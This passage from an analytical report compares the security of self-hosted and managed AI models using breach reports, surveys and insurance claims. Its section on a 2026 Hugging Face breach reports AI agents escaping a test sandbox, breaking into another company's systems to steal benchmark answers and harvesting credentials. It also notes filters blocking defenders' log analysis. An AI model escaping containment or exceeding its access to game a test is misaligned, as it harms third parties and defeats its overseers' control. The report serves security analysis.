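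Other measures work less well for small models. RAND assumes that an advanced model takes up terabytes, which makes a theft slow and easier to notice. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system. A limit of one megabit per second would still carry the text of hundreds of simultaneous conversations, but copying different models at that speed would take very different times:

- A model of 2 terabytes: about 185 days
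- The insurer's 16-gigabyte model: about 36 hours
- A 100-megabyte adapter: about 13 minutes

The limit would give a large developer months to notice the theft, but someone could still copy the insurer's model over a weekend. Some of the experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible with existing technology. A first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. SL5 is irrelevant to most operators. An insurer with a fine-tuned claims model has more reason to fear a criminal group or a departing employee than a foreign intelligence service. It should therefore complete SL2 and then add the SL3 measures against insiders.

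A developer that licenses out its models has to consider its customers' defences as well as its own. If a model is valuable or dangerous enough to need SL4, the developer should license it only to customers that can meet SL4 in their own data centres, and few ordinary companies can.

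## What incident reports show about managed services

An organization that can't secure a server well may do better to let a provider with more security staff host the model. But providers also make mistakes, which customers usually can't see or fix. The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Besides offering models for download, Hugging Face stores private files and runs programs for its users on its own servers.

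### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face's servers process datasets that users upload. The break-in began when a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in that process to run the attacker's code on a Hugging Face machine. According to Hugging Face, the attacker then collected credentials for its cloud accounts and server clusters, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it knew that the attacker was an AI agent system but not whose. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that its own models had broken in while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test and had left off the filters it uses in its products. The models escaped their isolated environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and broke in to get them.

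Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. It concluded that a capable person could have exploited the same weaknesses, which included unsafe dataset processing, overly broad access rights and long-lived credentials. The agents' advantage was being able to try thousands of routes.

The only customer content the agents reached was a set of solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, stored in five datasets, though they also read some search records. They took far more credentials than content. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists credentials for databases, messaging, code and cloud services, taken from machines in four regions. An attacker looking for customers' private models might have been able to do much more with the same access.

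Hugging Face closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. It advised users to check their accounts for unusual activity and replace their access tokens, the keys that let programs log in to an account. Replacing a token could take a day for an organization that uses it in dozens of automated jobs. Customers couldn't search Hugging Face's logs, so they had to rely on the company to tell them what the attacker had reached.

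### Commercial models that refused to help

Hugging Face used AI to analyze the logs of the attack. It first sent them to leading commercial models through their APIs. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

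The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials referenced in it, inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days because the team used AI, not because it hosted the model itself.

Customers can't turn off the filters built into managed services in an emergency. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security work, and other organizations could apply for such access before they need it. Hugging Face recommends keeping a tested model ready on one's own infrastructure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

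### Who was responsible for the breach

Several parties besides Hugging Face were involved. OpenAI's test environment included JFrog's Artifactory, a program for storing and fetching software packages, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. The agents staged the attack from a program that somebody was running on Modal, a cloud platform.

| Party | What it controlled | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
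| OpenAI | The models and the test environment | It reduced safeguards and did not stop the tests after early warnings |
| JFrog | Artifactory's code | The code had flaws that JFrog didn't know about |
| Modal's customer | Its own program on Modal | Anyone could use the program without a login |
| Some Hugging Face users | Their access tokens | 14 working tokens were publicly visible |
| Hugging Face | Dataset processing and internal credentials | Uploaded data could run code and reach too much |

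Early reports named Modal as a second victim. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, replied that a customer had left a program open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's platform was not compromised. Hugging Face amended its report to say so. Modal was applying the usual cloud rule that the provider secures the platform and the customer secures what it runs there. That position is reasonable, but an organization can still leave a program open to the internet on a managed platform, just as it can with an Ollama server.

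OpenAI and Hugging Face at first presented themselves as partners, and OpenAI's announcement included a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue. Within a week, Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' actions and for $100 million worth of computing. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, as Constantin reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

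OpenAI had warnings before the incident it called unprecedented. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, another OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, rejects the idea that the AI "went rogue" and argues that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

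#### Liability for what the agents did

No US court has decided whether a developer is liable when its models break into a computer on their own. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage as a result. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that switching off safeguards while a capable model has a route to the internet could count as reckless. They cite a 1991 appeals court decision upholding the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program damaged computers across the US without further direction from him.

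This argument is weakest on the word "intentionally", because the access must be intentional even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, but nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant the models to enter Hugging Face's.

Experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* consider the company that created the agent the most obvious target for civil claims, but they say victims may also be able to sue the company that deployed it or the company that was breached. Hugging Face could therefore have a claim against OpenAI while facing claims from its own customers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission was still assessing the companies' answers in early December and could open formal investigations that month. Fines could reach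 3% of yearly sales.

OpenAI was responsible for the attack, but that doesn't excuse the flaws in Hugging Face's servers, which any other attacker could have used and only Hugging Face could have fixed.

### Flaws that let one customer reach another

A managed platform often runs many customers' work on the same machines, so it needs barriers between them. In 2024, Wiz tested the AI platforms Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core by posing as an ordinary customer. On Hugging Face and Replicate, its researchers uploaded a model that contained their own code. On all three, they got past the barriers far enough to threaten other customers' private models or data. The providers fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them.

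In another incident that year, Hugging Face suspected that someone had obtained some of the secrets, such as passwords and keys, that customers had stored in Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company revoked a number of access tokens and notified the people affected.

In 2025, Wiz found a serious flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that lets containers use AI processors. A customer of a shared platform could have used the flaw to break out of a container and take over the machine, including whatever other customers were running on it. Many self-hosting operators use the same toolkit. The flaw is less dangerous to them if only their own staff run containers on the machine, although a malicious image from outside could still exploit it.

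The 2026 breach resembled Wiz's 2024 test of Hugging Face. In both cases, a user uploaded a file, a shared machine processed it, and code hidden in the file reached systems the user wasn't authorized to access. The flaws were different, but Hugging Face had known since 2024 that attackers could use uploads to break in.

Under CoSAI's framework, the provider is responsible for these failures, and customers can't install a better barrier on the provider's machines. A customer can pay for machines it doesn't share, if the provider offers them. It can also limit what each key stored with the provider gives access to, so that a stolen key exposes less.

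### Stolen keys and other people's bills

Under every cloud company's responsibility table, customers must protect their own login details, and many thefts from managed services require only a leaked key. The 14 Hugging Face tokens that OpenAI's agents found were already public, and all gave write access. OpenAI says the models also entered accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage to those services.

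Human thieves more often want free computing. Sysdig, which named this practice LLMjacking in 2024, estimated that a thief with a stolen cloud account could run up more than $46,000 a day in model charges. Suppose a key leaks on a Friday evening and nobody cancels it until Monday morning, 60 hours later. At that rate the bill would be

$46,000 × 60/24 = $115,000.

A hard limit of $500 per calendar day would cap the customer's loss at $2,000 over the four days. A budget tool that only sends warnings wouldn't help much if nobody read them before Monday.

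A stolen key can have worse consequences for a customer than the bill. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used keys stolen from customers to get into its Azure OpenAI Service, produce harmful images and sell access to others. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from the customer it belongs to.

Self-hosting limits this loss because a thief who gets into an operator's server can use only the operator's existing machines, unless the server is also connected to paid cloud models.

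A provider could still prevent many of these losses more easily than its customers can. It can search public code for its own keys and cancel any it finds, issue keys that expire quickly, and set a low spending limit by default. The customer is responsible for the leak, but leaked keys justify secure defaults as much as inference servers without passwords do.

### Products sold in both forms

Products that customers can either install themselves or use as a service are a closer comparison. None of the products in the four cases below was an AI model, but the division of work was the same.

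| Year | Product | Version that customers run | Version that the maker runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Microsoft Exchange (email) | Attackers broke into tens of thousands of servers | Not affected |
| 2023 | Microsoft Exchange | Not involved | Attackers read mail at 22 organizations |
| 2025 | Microsoft SharePoint (document sharing) | Attackers compromised more than 400 systems | Not affected |
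| 2026 | JFrog Artifactory | OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws; operators had to upgrade | JFrog installed the fix |

The SharePoint attacks are a strong example in favor of managed services, because SharePoint Online customers had to do nothing in response. For self-hosted servers, Microsoft released fixes for two flaws on 8 July 2025, but the fixes were incomplete and attackers found a way around them. Operators that had installed every update were still exposed until Microsoft began releasing better fixes on 20 July. They also had to replace their servers' cryptographic keys, because the attackers had stolen keys that could let them back into a patched server.

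Microsoft, which made the tool, bears some of the blame because its first fixes didn't work. The operators suffered the consequences, and waiting a few days to install the second fix could give an attacker enough time to get in.

In the Exchange Online intrusion of 2023, a group that Microsoft linked to China obtained a Microsoft key for signing tokens, which prove that a user has logged in. The group used the key to forge tokens and read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Strong passwords and multi-factor authentication didn't protect them, because the forged tokens let the attackers bypass the login.

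The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It described a series of avoidable errors, including leaving a signing key from 2016 in use. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the attack, using detailed logs that Microsoft then supplied only to customers on a more expensive plan. Most other victims therefore had no way to notice it.

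Artifactory is the most recent case and the closest to AI work. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) announced a fix on 27 July, when JFrog's cloud customers were already protected and its self-hosting customers had been told to upgrade. JFrog sells both versions, so it isn't criticizing a competitor when it says that self-hosted updates take more effort and coordination.

JFrog also says that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but doesn't specify the event. By OpenAI's timeline, agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, about six weeks before OpenAI had rebuilt the server and told JFrog about one of the flaws. Patching can start only after somebody notices the problem. JFrog's cloud service needed the fix too, and JFrog couldn't have made it before it knew about the flaws.

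Four cases are too few to show how often managed and self-hosted versions fail, especially since three come from one company and all are famous because something went badly wrong. Like the flaws in Ray, they do show that a provider can repair its service for everyone at once, while each self-hosting operator has to act for itself. But until the provider makes the repair, its customers may have no defence.

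### One failure, many customers

A provider's failure can reach many customers at once. Let *p* be the chance that an organization suffers a breach in a year if it hosts its own model. Let *q* be the chance of a breach at the provider, and *f* the share of customers that such a breach reaches. A customer's yearly risk from the provider is then

*q* × *f*,

and the managed service is safer for that customer if *q* × *f* is less than *p*. This leaves out the customer's own mistakes, such as leaked keys, which it can make in either arrangement.

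Suppose there are 10,000 organizations, *p* is 2%, *q* is 5% and *f* is 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how the two risks differ:

- If all of them self-host and their breaches are independent, about 200 suffer one each year, and the number rarely falls outside 170 to 230.
- If all of them use the same provider, the average is only 50 a year. In 19 years out of 20 there are none, and in the other year there are 1,000 at once.

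Each organization would be four times safer with the provider. A health ministry might still prefer the scattered breaches, because it could help 200 hospitals over a year more easily than 1,000 in the same week. An insurer covering all 10,000 would need enough money in reserve for the bad year.

Breaches of self-hosted systems aren't fully independent either, because operators that run the same software have the same flaws. Attackers used such flaws to compromise hundreds of SharePoint systems within days. A serious flaw in vLLM could expose operators of language models in the same way. Attackers would still have to reach each server separately, and servers on closed networks would be much harder to reach.

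In the known cases, *f* has been small. OpenAI's agents reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, the Exchange intruders chose 22 organizations from a vast number of customers, and Fireworks described its affected accounts as a limited set. But the attackers may have stopped there because they had what they wanted. OpenAI's agents, for example, were looking for the answers to a test. A criminal group with the same access might have taken everything it could. A provider with thousands of customers is also a more rewarding target than any one of them, which may raise *q* even when the provider's defences are good.

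### What providers disclose

Public reports cover only breaches that someone noticed and either chose or was required to disclose. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed records of its own security tests and found that its models had entered the production systems of three organizations because a misconfiguration had left some test environments connected to the internet. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three organizations had not noticed. Those two breaches might never have been counted without OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's review.

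Much of the account comes from the company at fault. On 21 July, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. It later acknowledged it had not connected its test to the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's August timeline, the alert that led to this discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published an independent investigation in August, but it covered the models' behaviour, not customers' losses.

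Microsoft also corrected its account of the Exchange intrusion. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation of how the attackers had obtained the signing key. It did not correct this explanation until March 2024, when it admitted it had no evidence that the key had been in the file it had identified as the source.

Self-hosting operators probably disclose even less than providers do. A provider that has a breach may have to notify thousands of customers, one of whom is likely to tell a reporter. A law firm that loses files through its own server may have to tell only a regulator and the affected clients. Attacks that a provider or operator stops rarely become public. The number of published breaches therefore can't be used as an incident rate, which also requires a count of the deployments at risk.

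## What surveys, insurance claims and statistical studies show about incident rates

Surveys about AI, like published breach reports, usually count incidents without counting the deployments at risk. Insurers know how many customers they cover and which ones filed claims, but the comparisons they have published so far are about email and remote access, not language models.

### AI incidents in IBM's surveys

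IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* has the figures closest to the question. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organizations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. At 13% of these organizations, an attack on an AI model or application had led to a breach. IBM divided those cases by the source of the AI.

| Source of the AI | Share of AI incidents | Who ran it |
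|---|---|---|
| Outside vendor, as an online service | 29% | Provider |
| Open source | 26% | Operator or a hosting company |
| Trained in-house | 26% | Operator or a managed platform |
| Outside vendor, on premises | 19% | Operator |

Online services accounted for 29% of the AI incidents, the largest of four shares but not a majority, although IBM's heading for these figures says "most". The two middle groups mix self-hosted and managed models, so self-hosting could account for anything from 19% to 71% of the incidents.

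If 13% of 600 organizations had an AI incident, that is only 78 organizations, of which about 23 blamed an online service and about 15 blamed vendor AI on premises. In a random sample of 78, each share would be uncertain by nine or ten percentage points. Ponemon didn't draw a random sample, and IBM warns that margins of error can't be applied to the results. IBM believes the sample leans towards organizations with mature security programmes. Ponemon also excluded breaches that compromised fewer than 2,960 or more than 113,620 records.

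For the next edition, Ponemon studied 602 organizations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) announced in July that more than 20% reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications. Some of the rise from 13% probably reflects wider use of AI, which would produce more incidents even if each deployment were as safe as before.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes "similar security incident rates" for open-source and vendor deployments but gives no figures. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026) summarizes the result as almost no difference between open-source and proprietary models. Neither comparison separates self-hosted from managed models, since both open-weight and proprietary models can run either way.

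IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes the research. It also sells security software and consulting, so it gains if readers conclude that they need more security products. It has no obvious reason to favour one kind of hosting, because it owns Red Hat, whose software runs both in clouds and in customers' data centres.

### Turning shares into rates

A large share of incidents may only mean that a product is popular. Let *s* be the share of incidents from one type of deployment and *u* that type's share of all deployments. Its incident rate, relative to the average for all types, is

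*s / u*.

IBM's 2025 report gives *s* but not *u*. Suppose that 70% of AI deployments were online services and 10% were vendor AI on premises, with the rest open source or trained in-house. These usage shares are invented. Then:

- Online services: 29/70 ≈ 0.41 times the average rate
- Vendor AI on premises: 19/10 = 1.9 times the average rate

Under the assumed usage shares, vendor AI on premises would have incidents at about 4.6 times the rate of online services, even though online services had more incidents in total. Other usage shares would give very different ratios.

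| Online services' share of use | Vendor AI on premises' share of use | On-premises rate divided by online rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 4.6 |
| 45% | 30% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.5 |

The two incident rates would be equal if online services were about one and a half times as common as vendor AI on premises. The true ratio is probably higher, since Deloitte's respondents used closed models over a network more than any other type. IBM's figures therefore suggest a slightly higher incident rate for vendor AI on premises, but that group has only about 15 organizations, so a handful of different answers could reverse the result.

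Incident rates also depend on what counts as one deployment. A bank's on-premises model may serve 20,000 employees, while a marketing team's subscription to an online service serves five. The bank's model could have more incidents per deployment than the subscription but fewer per user.

### Access controls and data on premises

Among organizations with an AI incident, 97% lacked proper access controls on their AI systems in the 2025 study and 92% in the 2026 study. These percentages mean little unless we know how common such controls are in general. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), 40% of the organizations in the 2026 study used access controls on AI models and data.

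If exactly 20% of the 602 organizations had an AI incident, that is about 120, of which some 110 lacked controls and 10 had them. In the whole sample, about 361 lacked controls and 241 had them. The shares with an AI incident would be:

- Without access controls: 110/361 ≈ 30%
- With access controls: 10/241 ≈ 4%

This difference is large and fits what the scans of open Ollama servers found, but it is rough. "Using" controls is a lower standard than having "proper" ones, so the two percentages may come from different questions. People who have just had a break-in are also more likely to judge their controls inadequate. Every organization in the sample had suffered some kind of breach, so neither percentage applies to organizations in general.

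IBM's figures on ordinary data also lack a denominator. In the 2026 study, 30% of breaches involved data stored on premises, more than any other location. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that on-premises systems experienced more breaches than private, public or hybrid clouds, which is correct as a count. The on-premises share was 20% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. On-premises storage may have become less safe, or companies may have moved more data back on premises. Ponemon also recruits a different set of organizations each year, which could alone change the figure.

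According to IBM, breaches of on-premises data cost the least in 2026, averaging $4.56 million, compared with $5.38 million for the public cloud and $5.39 million for data spread over several environments. An organization choosing where to put its data needs to know the expected yearly loss, which is the yearly breach rate multiplied by the average cost. At these averages, on-premises storage has a lower expected loss than the public cloud only if its breach rate is less than about 1.18 times the cloud's (5.38/4.56). IBM doesn't report either rate.

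Staffing seems to matter at least as much as location. In the 2025 study, breaches averaged $5.22 million at organizations with a severe shortage of security skills and $3.65 million at those with little or no shortage. That $1.57 million difference exceeds the $1.15 million difference between the storage locations with the highest and lowest average breach costs that year. IBM also associates migration to the cloud with breaches that cost about $175,000 more. It examined each factor separately, so a company's size or industry could explain some of these differences.

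### Claims for remote access

Insurance data comes closer to a true incident rate. At-Bay, a US company that sells cyber insurance and security services, covers close to 40,000 businesses. It can calculate claims per policy year, which is one business insured for one year.

At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) draws on more than 100,000 policy years from 2021 to early 2025. Its most relevant comparison concerns virtual private networks (VPNs), which let employees connect to a company's internal network from outside. A company can run the VPN on its own device, which it has to patch, or use a cloud service that the provider patches. Businesses with an on-premises VPN were nearly four times as likely as those with a cloud VPN or none to suffer a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment.

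| Published | Self-managed group | Comparison group | Relative risk of ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Cisco or Citrix VPN | Cloud-managed VPN or no VPN | 11 |
| October 2025 | Any on-premises VPN | Cloud VPN or no VPN | Nearly 4 |
| October 2025 | Cisco or Citrix VPN | No VPN detected | 6.8 |

The first row comes from At-Bay (2024) and the last from At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*. The comparison groups differ, so the fall from 11 to 6.8 doesn't show that these VPNs became safer.

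At-Bay says cloud services have an advantage because they patch centrally, so no customer can lag behind. According to Techzine, Adam Tyra, At-Bay's security chief for customers, says many organizations install Cisco and Citrix devices correctly but then fail to maintain them, missing patches and leaving old settings in place. He doesn't necessarily blame the products. The work is divided the same way for AI models, where an operator running vLLM installs the updates itself and a provider updates its own servers.

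The factor of four probably overstates the benefit of moving to a cloud VPN, because the comparison group includes businesses with no VPN at all. Some of those may have little on their network worth reaching from outside. Suppose the mixed group's average risk is 1, a fifth of its members have a cloud VPN with a risk of 2, and the rest have no VPN and a risk of 0.75:

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.

An on-premises VPN with a risk of 4 would then be only twice as risky as a cloud VPN. At-Bay would have to publish separate figures for the two groups to show the real difference. According to TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools could still leave*, At-Bay adjusted for how common each product was among its customers, which avoids the error of ranking products by their share of incidents.

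At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) has newer claims data but does not compare on-premises with cloud VPNs. Attackers got in through VPNs in 73% of ransomware attacks in 2025, up from 38% in 2023. The criminal group Akira drove much of this by attacking SonicWall devices, which 86% of its victims had. At-Bay concludes that Akira chose victims by their equipment, not by their size or industry. If a serious flaw appeared in a popular inference server, a small operator could not count on being too obscure to attack.

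#### Paying somebody else to watch

The same report has some evidence for a middle option between self-hosting and a managed service, in which a company keeps its own systems but pays outside experts to monitor them. Two thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or on weekends. The only victims that avoided full encryption of their data had such experts monitoring their systems around the clock, and no customer of At-Bay's own monitoring service filed an Akira claim.

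At-Bay sells the service, and it doesn't state how many customers that last result covers. If there were 300 and each would normally have had a 0.5% chance of an Akira claim, the chance of seeing no claims even from a useless service would be

(1 − 0.005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%.

With several thousand customers, luck would be a poor explanation.

#### Claims that begin at a supplier

A managed service moves some of a customer's risk to the provider, and insurance claims reflect this risk too. In 2025, 14% of At-Bay's cyberattack claims came from attacks that began at one of the policyholder's suppliers or clients. These claims cost $145,000 on average, compared with $433,000 for attacks through remote access. Because these figures are shares of claims and average costs, they don't show whether managed services or self-hosted systems fail more often.

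Claims of this kind also vary widely from year to year. Indirect ransomware, where an attack on a supplier or client causes the policyholder's loss, fell sharply in 2025. At-Bay attributes the fall to the absence of a large event like the 2024 attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers. The 2025 figures alone would therefore understate the risk from suppliers over a decade.

### Claims for email

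A second comparison is email, which some businesses run on their own Microsoft Exchange servers and others get through Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace. At-Bay's 2023 study *Ranking Email Security Solutions* reports significantly fewer incidents among businesses with cloud email than among those running their own email servers.

The following year's results were more complicated. At-Bay's *2024 InsurSec Rankings Report* (2024) covers more than 55,000 policy years. Google Workspace customers had 54% fewer email incidents than average and about a third as many as Microsoft 365 customers. Businesses with Microsoft Exchange had 55% more email incidents than average, according to *Email-driven cyber claims rose nearly 25% in 2023*.

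Coalition, another cyber insurer, found a similar ranking in its claims. Dark Reading's *When It Comes to Email Security, the Cloud You Pick Matters* reports that Microsoft 365 customers were 133% more likely to claim than Google Workspace customers. On-premises Exchange customers were almost three times as likely to claim, according to Kinetics, an IT firm. The table shows both insurers' figures as multiples of Google Workspace's rate.

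| Email system | Who runs it | At-Bay | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Google | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Microsoft 365 | Microsoft | About 3 | 2.3 |
| Microsoft Exchange | Mostly the customer | 3.4 | Almost 3 |

In both sets of claims, the gap between Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, both managed services, is wider than the gap between Microsoft 365 and self-hosted Exchange. In At-Bay's figures, Exchange is only slightly above Microsoft 365. A company that moved from Exchange to Microsoft 365 would have handed over a lot of work but reduced its claims modestly at best. Which provider a company chooses appears to matter more than whether it uses one, unless businesses that choose Google Workspace are less likely to claim anyway.

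The ranking also changes quickly. In the next study, Google Workspace was 29% below average and Microsoft 365 was 13% above, so the ratio between them shrank from about 3 to 1.6. Claims among Google's customers tripled in one year.

Email claims are a weak test of server security. Most of the financial fraud that At-Bay insures begins with an email, often a convincing false invoice that an employee pays, and who patches the mail server makes little difference to whether that happens. Coalition's *It's Time to Say Goodbye to On-Premises Microsoft Exchange* gives a narrower warning, more relevant to inference servers, that businesses that expose their Exchange servers to the public internet are significantly more likely to have an incident.

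### Who self-hosts, who notices and who reports

Even a correct incident rate can be misleading if businesses that self-host differ in other ways from those that don't. Size is the clearest example. In At-Bay's 2025 data, businesses with revenues above $100 million filed claims 6.7 times as often as those with revenues below $25 million. Coalition also finds that large businesses file claims more often.

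Suppose that hosting has no effect at all on risk. Small businesses have a 1% chance of a claim and large ones 6.7%. Out of 1,000 small businesses, 100 self-host, and out of 1,000 large ones, 500 do:

- Self-hosting: (100 × 1% + 500 × 6.7%) / 600 ≈ 5.8%
- Managed service: (900 × 1% + 500 × 6.7%) / 1,400 ≈ 3.0%

Self-hosting would look almost twice as dangerous simply because large businesses do more of it. Comparing businesses of similar size removes this error, but other differences are harder to measure. A hospital may self-host because it has sensitive records, which also attract criminals. A bank may self-host because it has an excellent security team, which would make self-hosting look safer than it would be for a law firm with one IT employee.

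Insurance claims also leave out some of the most careless operators, because insurers can turn away applicants with poor security or charge them more.

Another error arises because organizations can report only the incidents they notice. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) describes an autumn 2026 survey, sponsored by the security company RSA, of 2,551 security and technology leaders at organizations with at least 2,500 employees. Among those extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in use, 49% reported an incident involving an agent, compared with 17% of the least confident.

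RSA suggests that companies that had an incident may have then invested in security and become more confident, or that they may have less control than they think. Another possible explanation is that organizations able to find their agents are also better at noticing incidents. If half the organizations in each group had an incident, and 98% of those in the confident group noticed it compared with 34% in the other group, the survey would have produced the same figures.

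The rate that a researcher sees is therefore

true rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting.

Providers of managed services probably notice and disclose a larger share of their incidents than operators of self-hosted models do, which can make managed services look worse even when they have fewer incidents. As a hypothetical example, suppose self-hosted models have a true incident rate of 4% a year, and operators notice half of the incidents and report half of those. The reported rate is then 1%. If managed services have a true rate of 2%, but providers notice 90% of incidents and report 90% of those, their reported rate is 1.6%.

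Claims data also undercounts incidents, because a business usually claims only when a loss exceeds its deductible, the part it must pay itself. A stranger who uses an open Ollama server without permission costs the owner some electricity, and a thief who copies fine-tuned weights may cause no immediate expense, so few such incidents would reach an insurer.

### Separating the host's influence from its customers'

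Web hosting has an older version of the same problem. In shared hosting, one company runs many customers' websites on the same server. The host controls the operating system and web server software, while customers often choose and install software to manage their sites, such as WordPress. When criminals take over a site, either party may have been careless.

Tajalizadehkhoob, Van Goethem and colleagues (2017), in *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, tried to separate the two statistically. They examined 442,684 domains at 1,259 hosting providers and recorded 15 signs of security effort, including whether the software was up to date. A method called factor analysis, which looks for measurements that rise and fall together, reduced these to four factors:

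- content security, such as protection against malicious code in a page;
- webmaster security, which covers precautions by whoever runs the site;
- web infrastructure security, covering the server's own software;
- web application security, covering programs such as WordPress.

They then used a regression with a separate term for each provider to estimate how much of the difference between websites was associated with the choice of host. Providers had a significant influence on the last two factors. Their effect on the server software was expected, but they also affected how current the customers' own applications were, which would be the customer's responsibility under the usual cloud rule.

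The team compared these four factors with counts of phishing and malware at each provider. After allowing for provider size, the factors explained 10% to 19% of the variation. Moving from the worst tenth of providers to the best tenth in web application security was associated with a quarter as many phishing incidents.

This is better evidence than a comparison of claims, because the researchers measured both parties' precautions from outside and in the same way. It doesn't depend on anyone noticing an incident or reporting it to an insurer. But careful customers may prefer careful hosts, and that preference could account for some of the apparent influence. Most of the variation in abuse also remained unexplained.

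The study supports the argument that companies renting out machines for AI can reduce failures for which the rules hold their customers responsible. A cloud company would be doing what the better web hosts did if its one-click template installed a current version of Ollama behind a login. The study does not directly cover organizations that run their own hardware, since every website in it had a host.

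Centralizing decisions may help even without an outside provider. Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020), in *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, followed 504 US universities and colleges over four years. Those that made IT decisions centrally had fewer breaches, and the association was stronger at institutions with more varied computing environments. A university where every laboratory runs its own inference server could get some of the advantages of a managed service by running one shared server instead. The study concerns who makes decisions within an institution, so it can't show what moving to the cloud would do. The association may also arise because well-run universities are both more centralized and more secure.

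### How far the older results apply to AI

The VPN results are the most relevant to internet-facing inference servers, because outsiders can reach both kinds of software, attackers can scan for them, and both need to be patched quickly. If operators maintain inference servers as badly as they maintain VPNs, self-hosted servers open to the internet should also have more break-ins than managed ones.

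The insurer can keep self-hosting and still remove much of the risk that At-Bay measured if it puts its inference server on a closed network. A VPN has to accept connections from outside to be useful, but the claims assistant needs to serve only the insurer's own employees.

Attackers also gain different things from VPNs and model servers. A VPN gives them a way into the whole company's network, and ransomware gangs have had years to learn how to make money from that access. On the decoy model servers described earlier, most visitors only checked what was there. A model that holds customers' records or can run commands is worth more to a criminal, so the risk depends heavily on what the operator connects to it.

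This older evidence about email and VPNs is useful mainly for understanding late patching and unsafe settings. It doesn't cover fine-tuning drift or altered weights, which have no counterpart in those systems.

### A study that would settle more of the question

A randomized experiment would give the cleanest comparison of incident rates between self-hosted and managed models. Suppose a national health service plans to move the language models in 2,000 clinics from local servers to managed services but can't move them all at once. It could choose the order at random and compare incident rates at clinics that have moved with rates at those still waiting. Whether a clinic was self-hosting at any given time would then depend on the random order rather than on its size or caution.

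The researchers would have to look equally hard for incidents in both groups. They could plant false patient records and access keys, which nobody has an honest reason to use, in every clinic's system. Any attempt to use one would set off an alarm, even if neither the clinic nor the provider had noticed a break-in. An outside team would apply the same rules to every alarm and classify its cause, such as a missing password, an unpatched flaw, a stolen customer key or a failure at the provider. The team would count incidents per deployment per year and record what each cost.

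The trial would have to be large. Coalition's overall claims rate was 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). With the sample-size formula for the insurer's model tests, the number of deployments in each group, followed for a year, would be roughly:

- To tell a rate of 1.5% from one of 3%: 1,500
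- To tell 0.15% from 0.3%, if AI systems caused a tenth as many incidents: 15,600

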